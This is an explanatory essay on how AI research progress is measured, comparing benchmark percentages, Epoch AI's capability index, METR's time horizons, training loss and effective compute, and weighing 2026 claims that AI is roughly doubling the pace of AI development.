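# Measuring Research Progress in Units That Scale Linearly with Impact

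## What a linear measure of research output would be

A measure of research output is a number meant to show how much progress a field has made. In artificial intelligence, the usual measures are scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), the error a model makes in training, the time needed to train a model to a given standard, and counts of papers or lines of code. Almost any of these can show which of two results is better, but it is harder to determine how much better, which is what claims about the speed of research depend on.

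One such claim reached the general public in November 2026, when Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The story was based on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. A car that goes twice as quickly covers twice as many miles in an hour, but it is not obvious what unit of research output would take the place of miles.

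METR's public evidence measures progress mostly in points on a capability index. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR used an in-house Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI fits to models' scores on many benchmarks. Even with this index, estimates of the speed-up vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the estimate on the index at about 1.9 and the plausible range for the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check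 the doubling in any other unit.

The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at a factor of two. The threshold is crossed when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is the plausible cause. Most readers never see the unit in which that progress is measured. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rated catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 as low, but judged it plausible that they had passed the company's early warning threshold.

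### From researchers to impact

Research turns inputs into impact in stages. A laboratory spends money on people and computing power ("compute"). They use these to produce research results, such as a better way to train a model. The results make AI more capable, or make the same AI cheaper. People then use the AI for something they value, and that value is the impact. Doubling the output of one stage doesn't necessarily double the output of the next, so a measure taken at any earlier stage may not scale linearly with impact.

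Cotra's reading of the METR finding shows how much faster algorithmic efficiency must be improving if the growth rate of capability has doubled. Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency (how much performance a unit of compute yields), the factor researchers work on. If each factor supplied half of the growth at the old pace, and training compute keeps growing as before, efficiency's contribution has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of about 2 to 3 times.

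Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so speeding up their work does not speed up discovery in the same proportion. Cotra assumes a simple model in which labor and experiment compute matter equally and the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays the same, making discoveries 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes even more labor, perhaps 10 times the old amount by now. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

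So the same doubling is also a tripling or a tenfold increase, depending on what is measured. Cotra calls the labor figure very uncertain, and it depends on the square-root assumption. But in any model where compute matters at all, the labor multiple is higher than the capability multiple. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project make the same distinction in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warning that a 1.7-fold pace of overall progress is a much bigger deal than employees being 1.7 times as productive. Linch (2026) notes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would still have taken more than half as long as it did.

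The word "output" also covers more than one link. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sensibly sorts the company's evidence into inputs, process and outputs, but the outputs include lines of code, experiments and a capability index. Researchers produce code and experiments on the way to a result, while capability comes after the result.

Over long periods, these choices lead to very different estimates of how much a field's output has grown. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and patents double about every ten years, while measures built on benchmarks double every 2.5 to 3 years. Over a decade, output therefore grows about twofold measured by papers and patents, but tenfold to sixteenfold measured by benchmarks. Since 2012, however, patents have grown about as fast as the benchmark measures. Douglas and Verstyuk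 also point out that each of these outputs is an input to something else, such as medical diagnosis, so there is no natural final output to measure.

### Better, a bigger jump, twice as much

The usual way to decide which claims a number can support comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years without agreeing on whether human sensation can be measured. In response, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) suggested that there are several kinds of measurement, which can be told apart by how the numbers can be changed without changing their meaning.

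An ordinal scale records only order, so it can show that one result is better than another but not by how much. In a race, first place is the same whether the winner finished a stride or a minute ahead. One can replace the values on an ordinal scale with any others that keep the order, even if the gaps between them change. Mathematicians call this a monotonic transformation.

An interval scale also fixes the relative size of the gaps between values. The gap from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the gap from 30 to 40, and it is still twice as big in Fahrenheit. But the scale has no true zero, so 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30. When both temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit, the ratio drops from 2 to about 1.6.

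A ratio scale also has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on such a scale. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 30°C and 60°C are about 303 and 333 kelvins, so the warmer object is about a tenth hotter, not twice as hot.

The claim "research is going twice as fast" needs only an interval scale, on which equal gaps represent equal amounts. Pace is the gap between two levels divided by the time between them, and gaps on an interval scale can be compared as ratios even though levels cannot. Stevens noted that calendars work this way. Twenty years are twice as long as ten, although the year 2000 is not double the year 1000 in any useful sense. Claims such as "AI is twice as capable" or "research output grows 30 percent a year" also need a true zero.

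Averaging assumes that the gaps between adjacent points on a scale are equal. Psychologists regularly average ordinal scores anyway, often with fruitful results. Stevens saw little to gain from banning the practice, but warned that the answers are wrong to the extent that the gaps are unequal. He also offered a test. If a scale serves its purpose just as well after every number on it is squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale. Squaring or cubing the scores on a benchmark leaderboard leaves the models in the same order, so a leaderboard used only to rank models is not an interval scale.

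A linear measure requires a way to tell whether two gaps are equal, and people once disputed how to do this even for temperature. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the physicist Ernst Mach's argument. Different thermometer liquids expand at different rates, and the ratio between those rates changes with temperature, so two thermometers can disagree on whether two rises in temperature were the same size. Mach held that there is no fact of the matter until people choose a standard liquid. Realists about measurement reply that scientists keep reducing their errors, which would be strange if there were no true value to get closer to. Whoever is right about temperature, there is not yet an agreed instrument for measuring AI capability.

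### The same three scores in three units

Three successive models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same test. One can express these results as percentages, as odds (right answers per wrong answer), or as log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

| Unit | First model | Second model | Third model | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 50 | 73 | 88 | 0.65 |
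| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Odds | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

(The last two scores are rounded from 73.1% and 88.1%, which is why the odds come out at 2.7 and 7.4.)

Measured in points, the gains shrink from 23 to 15, so progress slowed by a third. Measured in log-odds, progress was steady. Measured in odds, the gains grow from 1.7 to 4.7, so progress was 2.7 times as fast in the second year as in the first. The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the three models are always in the same order. Further study of the test results can't settle which row is right, because every row contains the same information.

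Which unit is linear in impact depends on how the model is used. Suppose it answers customers' questions, a person checks every answer, and each correct one saves a dollar. A hundred questions are then worth $50, $73 and $88 with the three models. Each added percentage point adds the same value, so percentage points are the linear unit and the second gain was smaller than the first. Now suppose the model works alone through a queue of tasks until it makes a mistake and someone has to step in. The average number of tasks it finishes before its first failure equals its odds of success on a task. If every finished task is worth the same, odds are the linear unit and progress sped up.

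Log-odds are harder to connect to monetary value. They are convenient in statistical models of test-taking, but that doesn't make them a measure of value. The same is true of capability indices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), whose approach Epoch AI also uses in the ECI, assumes that accuracy rises roughly linearly with capability until a test becomes too easy or too hard.

A measure of impact therefore has to specify what is affected and for whom. A method that halves the cost of training is worth half the training bill to a laboratory that wants to save money. To a laboratory that spends the savings on a larger model, the method is worth whatever the larger model can do that the old one could not. Its value to the economy depends on whether customers want those added capabilities. A measure that is linear in the first of these values can be highly nonlinear in the other two.

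### Four tests

With the impact named, a good unit of research output would pass four tests:

1. Equal steps have equal value, wherever on the scale they fall.
2. Independent results add up.
3. The measure does not saturate.
4. It is hard to inflate without real progress.

A measure of research output is linear in impact if equal steps on it have equal value. A rough check is to ask whether the person who cares about the impact would value the step from 10 to 11 as much as the step from 90 to 91.

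Length is easy to measure partly because the lengths of two rods laid end to end add up. The physicist Norman Campbell, among others, treated this kind of operation as the foundation of measurement, though Stevens thought its importance overrated, and temperature can be measured without it. Additivity is useful for research because people want to total what a laboratory did in a year, but it can conflict with equal value. Suppose two unrelated tricks each halve the cost of a $100 training run, so that together they bring it down to $25. Counted in halvings, they add up to two, but the first halving saves whoever pays for the run $50 and the second saves only $25, so halvings don't have equal value. Counted in dollars, each trick would save $50 on its own, but together they save $75 rather than $100, so dollars aren't additive. Neither unit passes both tests, because the value of one trick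 depends on whether the laboratory already has the other.

Tests with a maximum score have a familiar problem called saturation: once models reach 100%, the score can't reflect further improvement. Douglas and Verstyuk mention MNIST, a well-known image-recognition task on which modern models already score perfectly. Their own index avoids saturation by adding new tasks as they appear, but the size of a step on the index then depends partly on which tasks people decide to add.

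Lines of code are the obvious concern under the last test. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the number of lines each of its engineers merged per day stayed level from 2021 through 2024, then climbed from 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. The increase plainly reflects a real change, but a model can write a long program where a short one would do. METR's Thomas Kwa also argues that how much extra research a given multiple of code implies depends on how much all the other work slows research down.

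### Why an intelligence explosion is a question about rates

A linear measure matters most for forecasting an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on until progress is far faster than people alone could achieve. Linch believes this loop, also called recursive self-improvement, is already in its early-to-middle stages; Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is skeptical. A ranking of models can't settle the disagreement, because each new model beats the last whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. We need to know how long equal steps in capability take. If they take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and the wait keeps halving, any number of steps fits inside 24 months. If they take 12, then 18, then 27, the loop is slowing down. But shorter waits don't prove that progress is accelerating if the steps are also getting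 smaller, and only a measure with equal steps can rule that out. Forecasters change their predictions substantially in response to such rates. In August 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures team gave even odds that, before 2029, AI would reach the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. After the METR report, which Lifland and colleagues interpreted as showing a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, the whole team thought 2027 was likely.

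## Benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons

Much of the public evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from two charts. Epoch AI's capability index rises in nearly a straight line, somewhat steeper since 2024, which looks like steady improvement. METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete curves upward exponentially, which looks like a take-off. Both groups start with data on whether models pass or fail tests, and most of the difference between the charts comes from how each group converts passes into a unit.

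### Percentages of problems solved

The simplest unit is the percentage of a benchmark's problems that a model solves. It has a true zero, and a model that scores 20% has solved twice as many problems as one that scores 10%. But people rarely care about the problems themselves. They want to know how good the model is at mathematics or programming, which the percentage measures poorly.

A benchmark has a floor as well as the ceiling at which it saturates. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, or about 25% if the questions have four options and the models guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that scores separate models only between the floor and the ceiling, and that models pass through this range quickly. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. So scores on a single benchmark usually start flat, climb, and flatten out again, even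 if the models improve at a constant pace.

Between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, how much a given improvement raises the score depends on the mix of problems. For example, a test might have 100 problems at five levels of difficulty, with 60 at the second level and 10 at each of the others. A model that solves everything up to its own level, and improves by one level a year, scores 10%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% in successive years. The first year's gain is six times the second's only because the test has six times as many problems at the second level as at the third.

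Tests of the same subject can also give very different scores. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Neither score is obviously the right measure of its mathematical ability.

### How the ECI gets its points

Long before AI, exam boards faced the problem that students' percentages on an easy paper and a hard one can't be compared directly. Statisticians address this with item response theory, which gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls one version of this method the workhorse of educational testing since the 1960s.

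The ECI treats models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Its formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply its scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

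This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. A is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark and two units above A. Epoch AI does this with 41 benchmarks and requires at least four results for each model. It then stretches and shifts the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150.

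At no point does anyone measure a gap in capability directly. The gaps come from running the logistic curve backwards:

C − D = (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

This is the log-odds of a right answer divided by the slope. A different S-shaped curve would give different gaps. The table shows the results for scores of 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark under the logistic curve, the curve based on the normal distribution, and the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly.

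| Assumed curve | Capability at 50% | Capability at 73% | Capability at 88% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal | 0 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.9 |
| Cauchy | 0 | 0.89 | 2.54 | 1.9 |

Data can help to choose between these curves. The same shape has to fit every benchmark, so a badly wrong one would show up as poor predictions. But another choice is out of reach of any data. Write c for e^C and d for e^D. The formula then becomes:

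score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. The only change is that capability is now c, which grows exponentially whenever C rises linearly. Epoch uses differences between capability and difficulty, but ratios would have fitted equally well.

Epoch AI nevertheless has a reasonable case for calling ECI a linear scale. On any one benchmark, an extra point of ECI multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor wherever the model starts, though the factor differs between benchmarks because their slopes differ. Epoch says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

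### How METR gets its hours

METR's unit is much easier to understand than an ECI point. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring an AI by how long its tasks take people. As METR applied the method through most of 2026, it had four steps:

1. METR assembles tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, covering everything from one-second actions to jobs of more than 20 hours.
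2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure instead.
3. Each AI attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve in the last step is:

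P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI's time horizon, and α is how sharply the success rate drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, there were about a third that GPT-5 always solved, another third that it never solved, and the rest it solved sometimes.

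METR's formula is the ECI's formula with log h in place of C and log t in place of D, so the horizon h corresponds to c, the exponential version of capability. METR measures the difficulty of most tasks by timing them, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the scores. This gives METR a reason outside the statistics for choosing hours as its unit.

The formula also explains why steady gains in score turn into exponential growth in hours. Solving it for the horizon gives:

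h = t × (odds of success)^(1/α)

If α is 1, an AI that completes half of all one-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour. The horizon is 2.7 hours if it completes 73% of them, 7.4 hours at 88%, and about 20 hours at 95%. Each equal step in the log-odds of success multiplies the horizon by the same amount.

The same thing happens with the score on the whole suite. There are about 16 doublings between one second and 20 hours. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks, so an AI has to gain about 6 percentage points to double its horizon. A model line that gains 6 points every four months will then double its horizon every four months. Ten such gains add 60 points to the score and multiply the horizon by about a thousand.

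### One picture on two axes

Gregory Lewis centered an August 2026 critique of capability scales on this. He found that METR's horizons do follow the raw score in this way, doubling about every 6 points, and that the chart of raw scores over time looks much like the chart of horizons on a logarithmic axis. He concluded that the ECI line and the time-horizon curve are essentially the same chart with a transformed axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

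*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) strongly supports the first half of this. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs, using item response theory to estimate each one's ability on the same kind of scale as the ECI. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). They were closer to METR's published horizons than the paper's own improved horizon estimates were.

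Lewis's comparison of two Anthropic models illustrates why the choice of axis matters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability is linear in minutes, it is very hard to believe that a single version upgrade added 426 minutes, more than the whole history of computing up to and including Opus 4.5.

The numbers in this example are shaky, as Lewis partly concedes. In a March note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops to about 431 minutes without the publicly available tasks, while most other models' horizons barely change. The upgrade would then be worth about 0.5 times all earlier progress instead of 1.5 times. But the argument doesn't depend on these two models, because anything that keeps doubling gains more in its latest doubling than in all its earlier growth. Someone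 who thinks minutes are linear in capability therefore has to accept, every few months, that the latest doubling brought more progress than everything before it.

Thomas Kwa, a METR staff member who helped create the time-horizon measure, wrote in a January note (METR, 2026) that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs half as many human interventions, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

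#### Whose exponential is it?

Lewis also suggests that the exponential may arise because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. A mathematics student can answer in an hour an exam question that would take most people weeks with the textbooks, yet few would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. Research on human test-taking supports this idea, since completion times typically follow a lognormal distribution and differences in ability act as multipliers on them. Similarly, METR found that its own engineers worked about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks from METR's codebase.

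On this view, the difficulty of the tasks AI can do could be rising at a steady pace, while the time people need doubles with each step in difficulty. The exponential growth in time horizons would then come from how human completion time increases with difficulty. Tasks would also have no fixed length, because a more skilled person could finish a two-hour task in one hour.

A decent reply is that human time is valuable however it relates to difficulty. Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and an employer who pays by the hour cares about hours. But the horizon is only loosely linked to value. According to Kwa, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success at them.

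Nguyen and Fithian tested a narrower question, whether each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It nearly does over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Equal steps on METR's logarithmic axis are therefore not all equally hard. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

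### Did progress speed up in 2024?

If the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon are even roughly linear measures of progress, a steeper slope means faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to part of each measure's data and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models.

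Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and WeirdML showed none. A pair of straight lines best fit each of the three, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon, so acceleration on that measure means that the horizon's doubling time got shorter.

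Lewis suspects that the choice of benchmarks may make newer models' gains look larger. Most of the many benchmarks written since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Adding them to an index shifts its measure of general capability toward those strengths. As evidence, he notes that benchmarks released from 2024 on have ECI slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks.

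METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter consists mostly of very short single actions, while nearly all the rest are longer tasks. Progress appears to speed up just where models pass from one kind to the other, but this may be because longer tasks separate models more sharply. An AI that gets each action right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 consecutive actions 37% of the time. At 99.5% per action, it completes the task 61% of the time, so a difference of half a percentage point on the short actions becomes 24 points on the long task. If this explains the speed-up, the agreement between METR's chart and Epoch's is much weaker confirmation than it looks, since both could have the same flaw.

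This argument is clever, but it depends on a lot being true. Smoothly relabeling a scale can make steady progress appear to accelerate gradually, but it can't produce a sudden bend at a particular date. To explain such a bend, Lewis has to find that each measure's scale itself bends at exactly the level models had reached in 2024. On the other hand, Epoch's data don't establish that the change was sudden. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the later models' results almost as well as the two straight lines, and Epoch could not determine a precise rate.

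The WeirdML results are consistent with both explanations. Lewis treats WeirdML as something like a control, since it is a single benchmark with no seam and a gentle slope. Epoch attributes the results to test conditions that recent training has not targeted, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. It accepts that its other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train on the results, so other skills may not have sped up as much.

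### Which METR numbers hold up

METR defends the trend in its time horizons more firmly than any single value. When it reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He stands by the long-run trend, which as of January was one doubling every six to seven months, and by the resulting forecast that horizons would reach a month of work around 2030.

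If every human completion time is too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor as well, but the doubling time doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

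An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend. METR has few measured human times for its longest tasks. Barry, commenting on Moss's analysis, put the number at something like 5 of the longest 30. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in the estimated times could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time, and asks METR for the data to check.

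The fitted curve also makes horizons unreliable near the top of the suite. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Since a model can do better on the tasks and get a shorter horizon, horizons aren't reliable to the nearest hour. Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%, though Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty.

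### What data could settle

Experiments could address much of the dispute about 2024. The most useful one would run old and new models on a single large set of tasks, with constant slopes and a range of difficulty wide enough that no model hits the floor or ceiling. If the bend remained, that would count against Lewis's explanation. Repeating the experiment outside mathematics and programming would show how general the speed-up was. Measuring how long humans take on the longest tasks would settle most of the argument about the doubling rate.

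Forecasting progress is harder than measuring it, because different curves can fit the same past data. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's results, and all four described the data equally well. The straight-line version predicted a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, while a gently accelerating one predicted November 2027. Data from more models will eventually show which curve fits best, but by then the forecast will be less useful.

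No test result can show whether an index C or e^C is the better measure of capability, or whether another doubling of the time horizon is as big an improvement as the last, because both depend on what people use the models for.

### The figures for November 2026

In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

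Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated about that pace from METR's January figures, compared with threefold a year before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which has not happened so far. But METR also added new tasks, because its old suite could not measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. The previous change to the suite, an enlargement in January, cut METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the old relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. If difficulty for AI rises more slowly with task length than before, horizons will grow faster even if AI improves at the same pace.

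New tasks also make old forecasts hard to score. In early 2026, Cotra guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on the kind of software tasks METR used would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure those horizons. The 27-hour figure is well below that, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

A 27-hour horizon means the best models succeed about half the time on tasks of this kind that take a skilled person 27 hours. It doesn't mean they can work unattended for 27 hours, because models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't cover every sort of work. When METR tried tasks that call for judgment, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's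 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with AI companies' own records of the tasks their models complete. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The ECI also rose. Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record. In September, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At the old conversion rate of 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that trend equals a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's 3.6. The similarity suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but if Lewis is right, it adds little independent evidence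 about the pace of progress.

A model at 174 is 5 points better than one at 169, which is about four months of progress at the recent trend. Calling it 3% better would be wrong, because the scale has no true zero. METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before is harder to assess. According to Mowshowitz, the comparison is with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when scores were lower. If a point near 170 represents half as much improvement as a point near 150, then gaining twice as many points a year is the same pace as before, but if it represents more improvement than a point near 150, the pace has more than doubled.

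## Training loss, training efficiency and speedrun times

Researchers who train language models usually judge whether an idea worked by the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rather than waiting for a benchmark score. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. Researchers usually calculate this average on text the model did not train on, and call it validation loss.

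At a loss of 3.28, a model predicts about as well as someone guessing among 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). At 2.28, it would be guessing among about 10. The number is precise and cheap to get, but equal drops in loss are not equally hard to achieve. Loss falls with training compute along a power law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

- L is the loss and C is the training compute.
- E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable.
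- A sets the size of the remaining, reducible loss.
- α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an irreducible loss of 1.9 and an α of 0.093 from its own experiments. The 2022 Chinchilla scaling-law study, which used different text and split it into tokens differently, got an α of 0.154. The table gives the extra compute needed for three equal drops in loss under each exponent.

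| Drop in reducible loss | Compute needed if α = 0.154 | Compute needed if α = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.5 | 6.5 times as much | 22 times as much |
| 1.5 to 1.0 | 14 times as much | 78 times as much |
| 1.0 to 0.5 | 90 times as much | 1,700 times as much |

These multiples compound, so even with the larger exponent, all three drops together take about 8,000 times the original compute. A chart of loss over time can therefore flatten while the effort behind it grows greatly. A drop can also take a lot of compute without being useful to anyone, so the compute it takes doesn't determine what it is worth.

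### From a drop in loss to effective compute

The usual way around the problem is to express a better training method as the compute it saves:

1. Train models of several sizes with the old method and fit the curve linking loss to compute.
2. Train a model with the new method and record its loss.
3. Use the curve to find how much compute the old method would have needed to reach that loss.
4. Divide this by the compute the new method used.

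The result is the compute-equivalent gain, which serves as the algorithmic-efficiency factor in effective compute.

Suppose a new method cuts the reducible loss from 1.0 to 0.9 without using any more compute. The gain is (1.0 / 0.9)^(1/α), which is about 2 if α is 0.154 and about 3 if α is 0.093. Researchers measure α, and an error in that measurement makes the estimate of progress wrong too. Comparing models also requires using the same test text, because some text is easier to predict.

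People often estimate total progress by multiplying the gains from separate improvements, which assumes that the improvements don't overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of model, but combining all the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. They also list advances that the method doesn't measure, such as training a model to follow instructions, which makes it far more useful without making its initial training more efficient.

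### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The conversion gives a single number only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Many improvements do, but the most important one that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, does not.

This is because transformers have a larger exponent. Leaving out constants, suppose reducible loss is C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. The new method then needs only C^(a/b) units of compute to match what the old method achieves with C units. The compute-equivalent gain is C^(1 − a/b), which grows with C.

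In the experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all the improvements they reviewed. Two of these, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the total gain was well under 100-fold. The extrapolation is long, since the models they trained had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the result is sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs. But the exponents differed enough that a single multiplier describes the switch to transformers poorly.

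The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share the same design but are trained with exponentially growing compute. Their algorithmic efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The 63% annual rise requires only more compute, with no new ideas after the first model. Anyone who treats effective compute as research output multiplied by spending would therefore credit researchers with gains that came from spending.

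### Will cheap models catch up?

Even a correct figure for effective compute doesn't determine how far apart two models are in practice. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) compares developers who spend exponentially more on training each year with developers on a small fixed budget. Better chips and shared algorithms make effective compute grow exponentially for both groups, but it grows faster for those who increase their spending.

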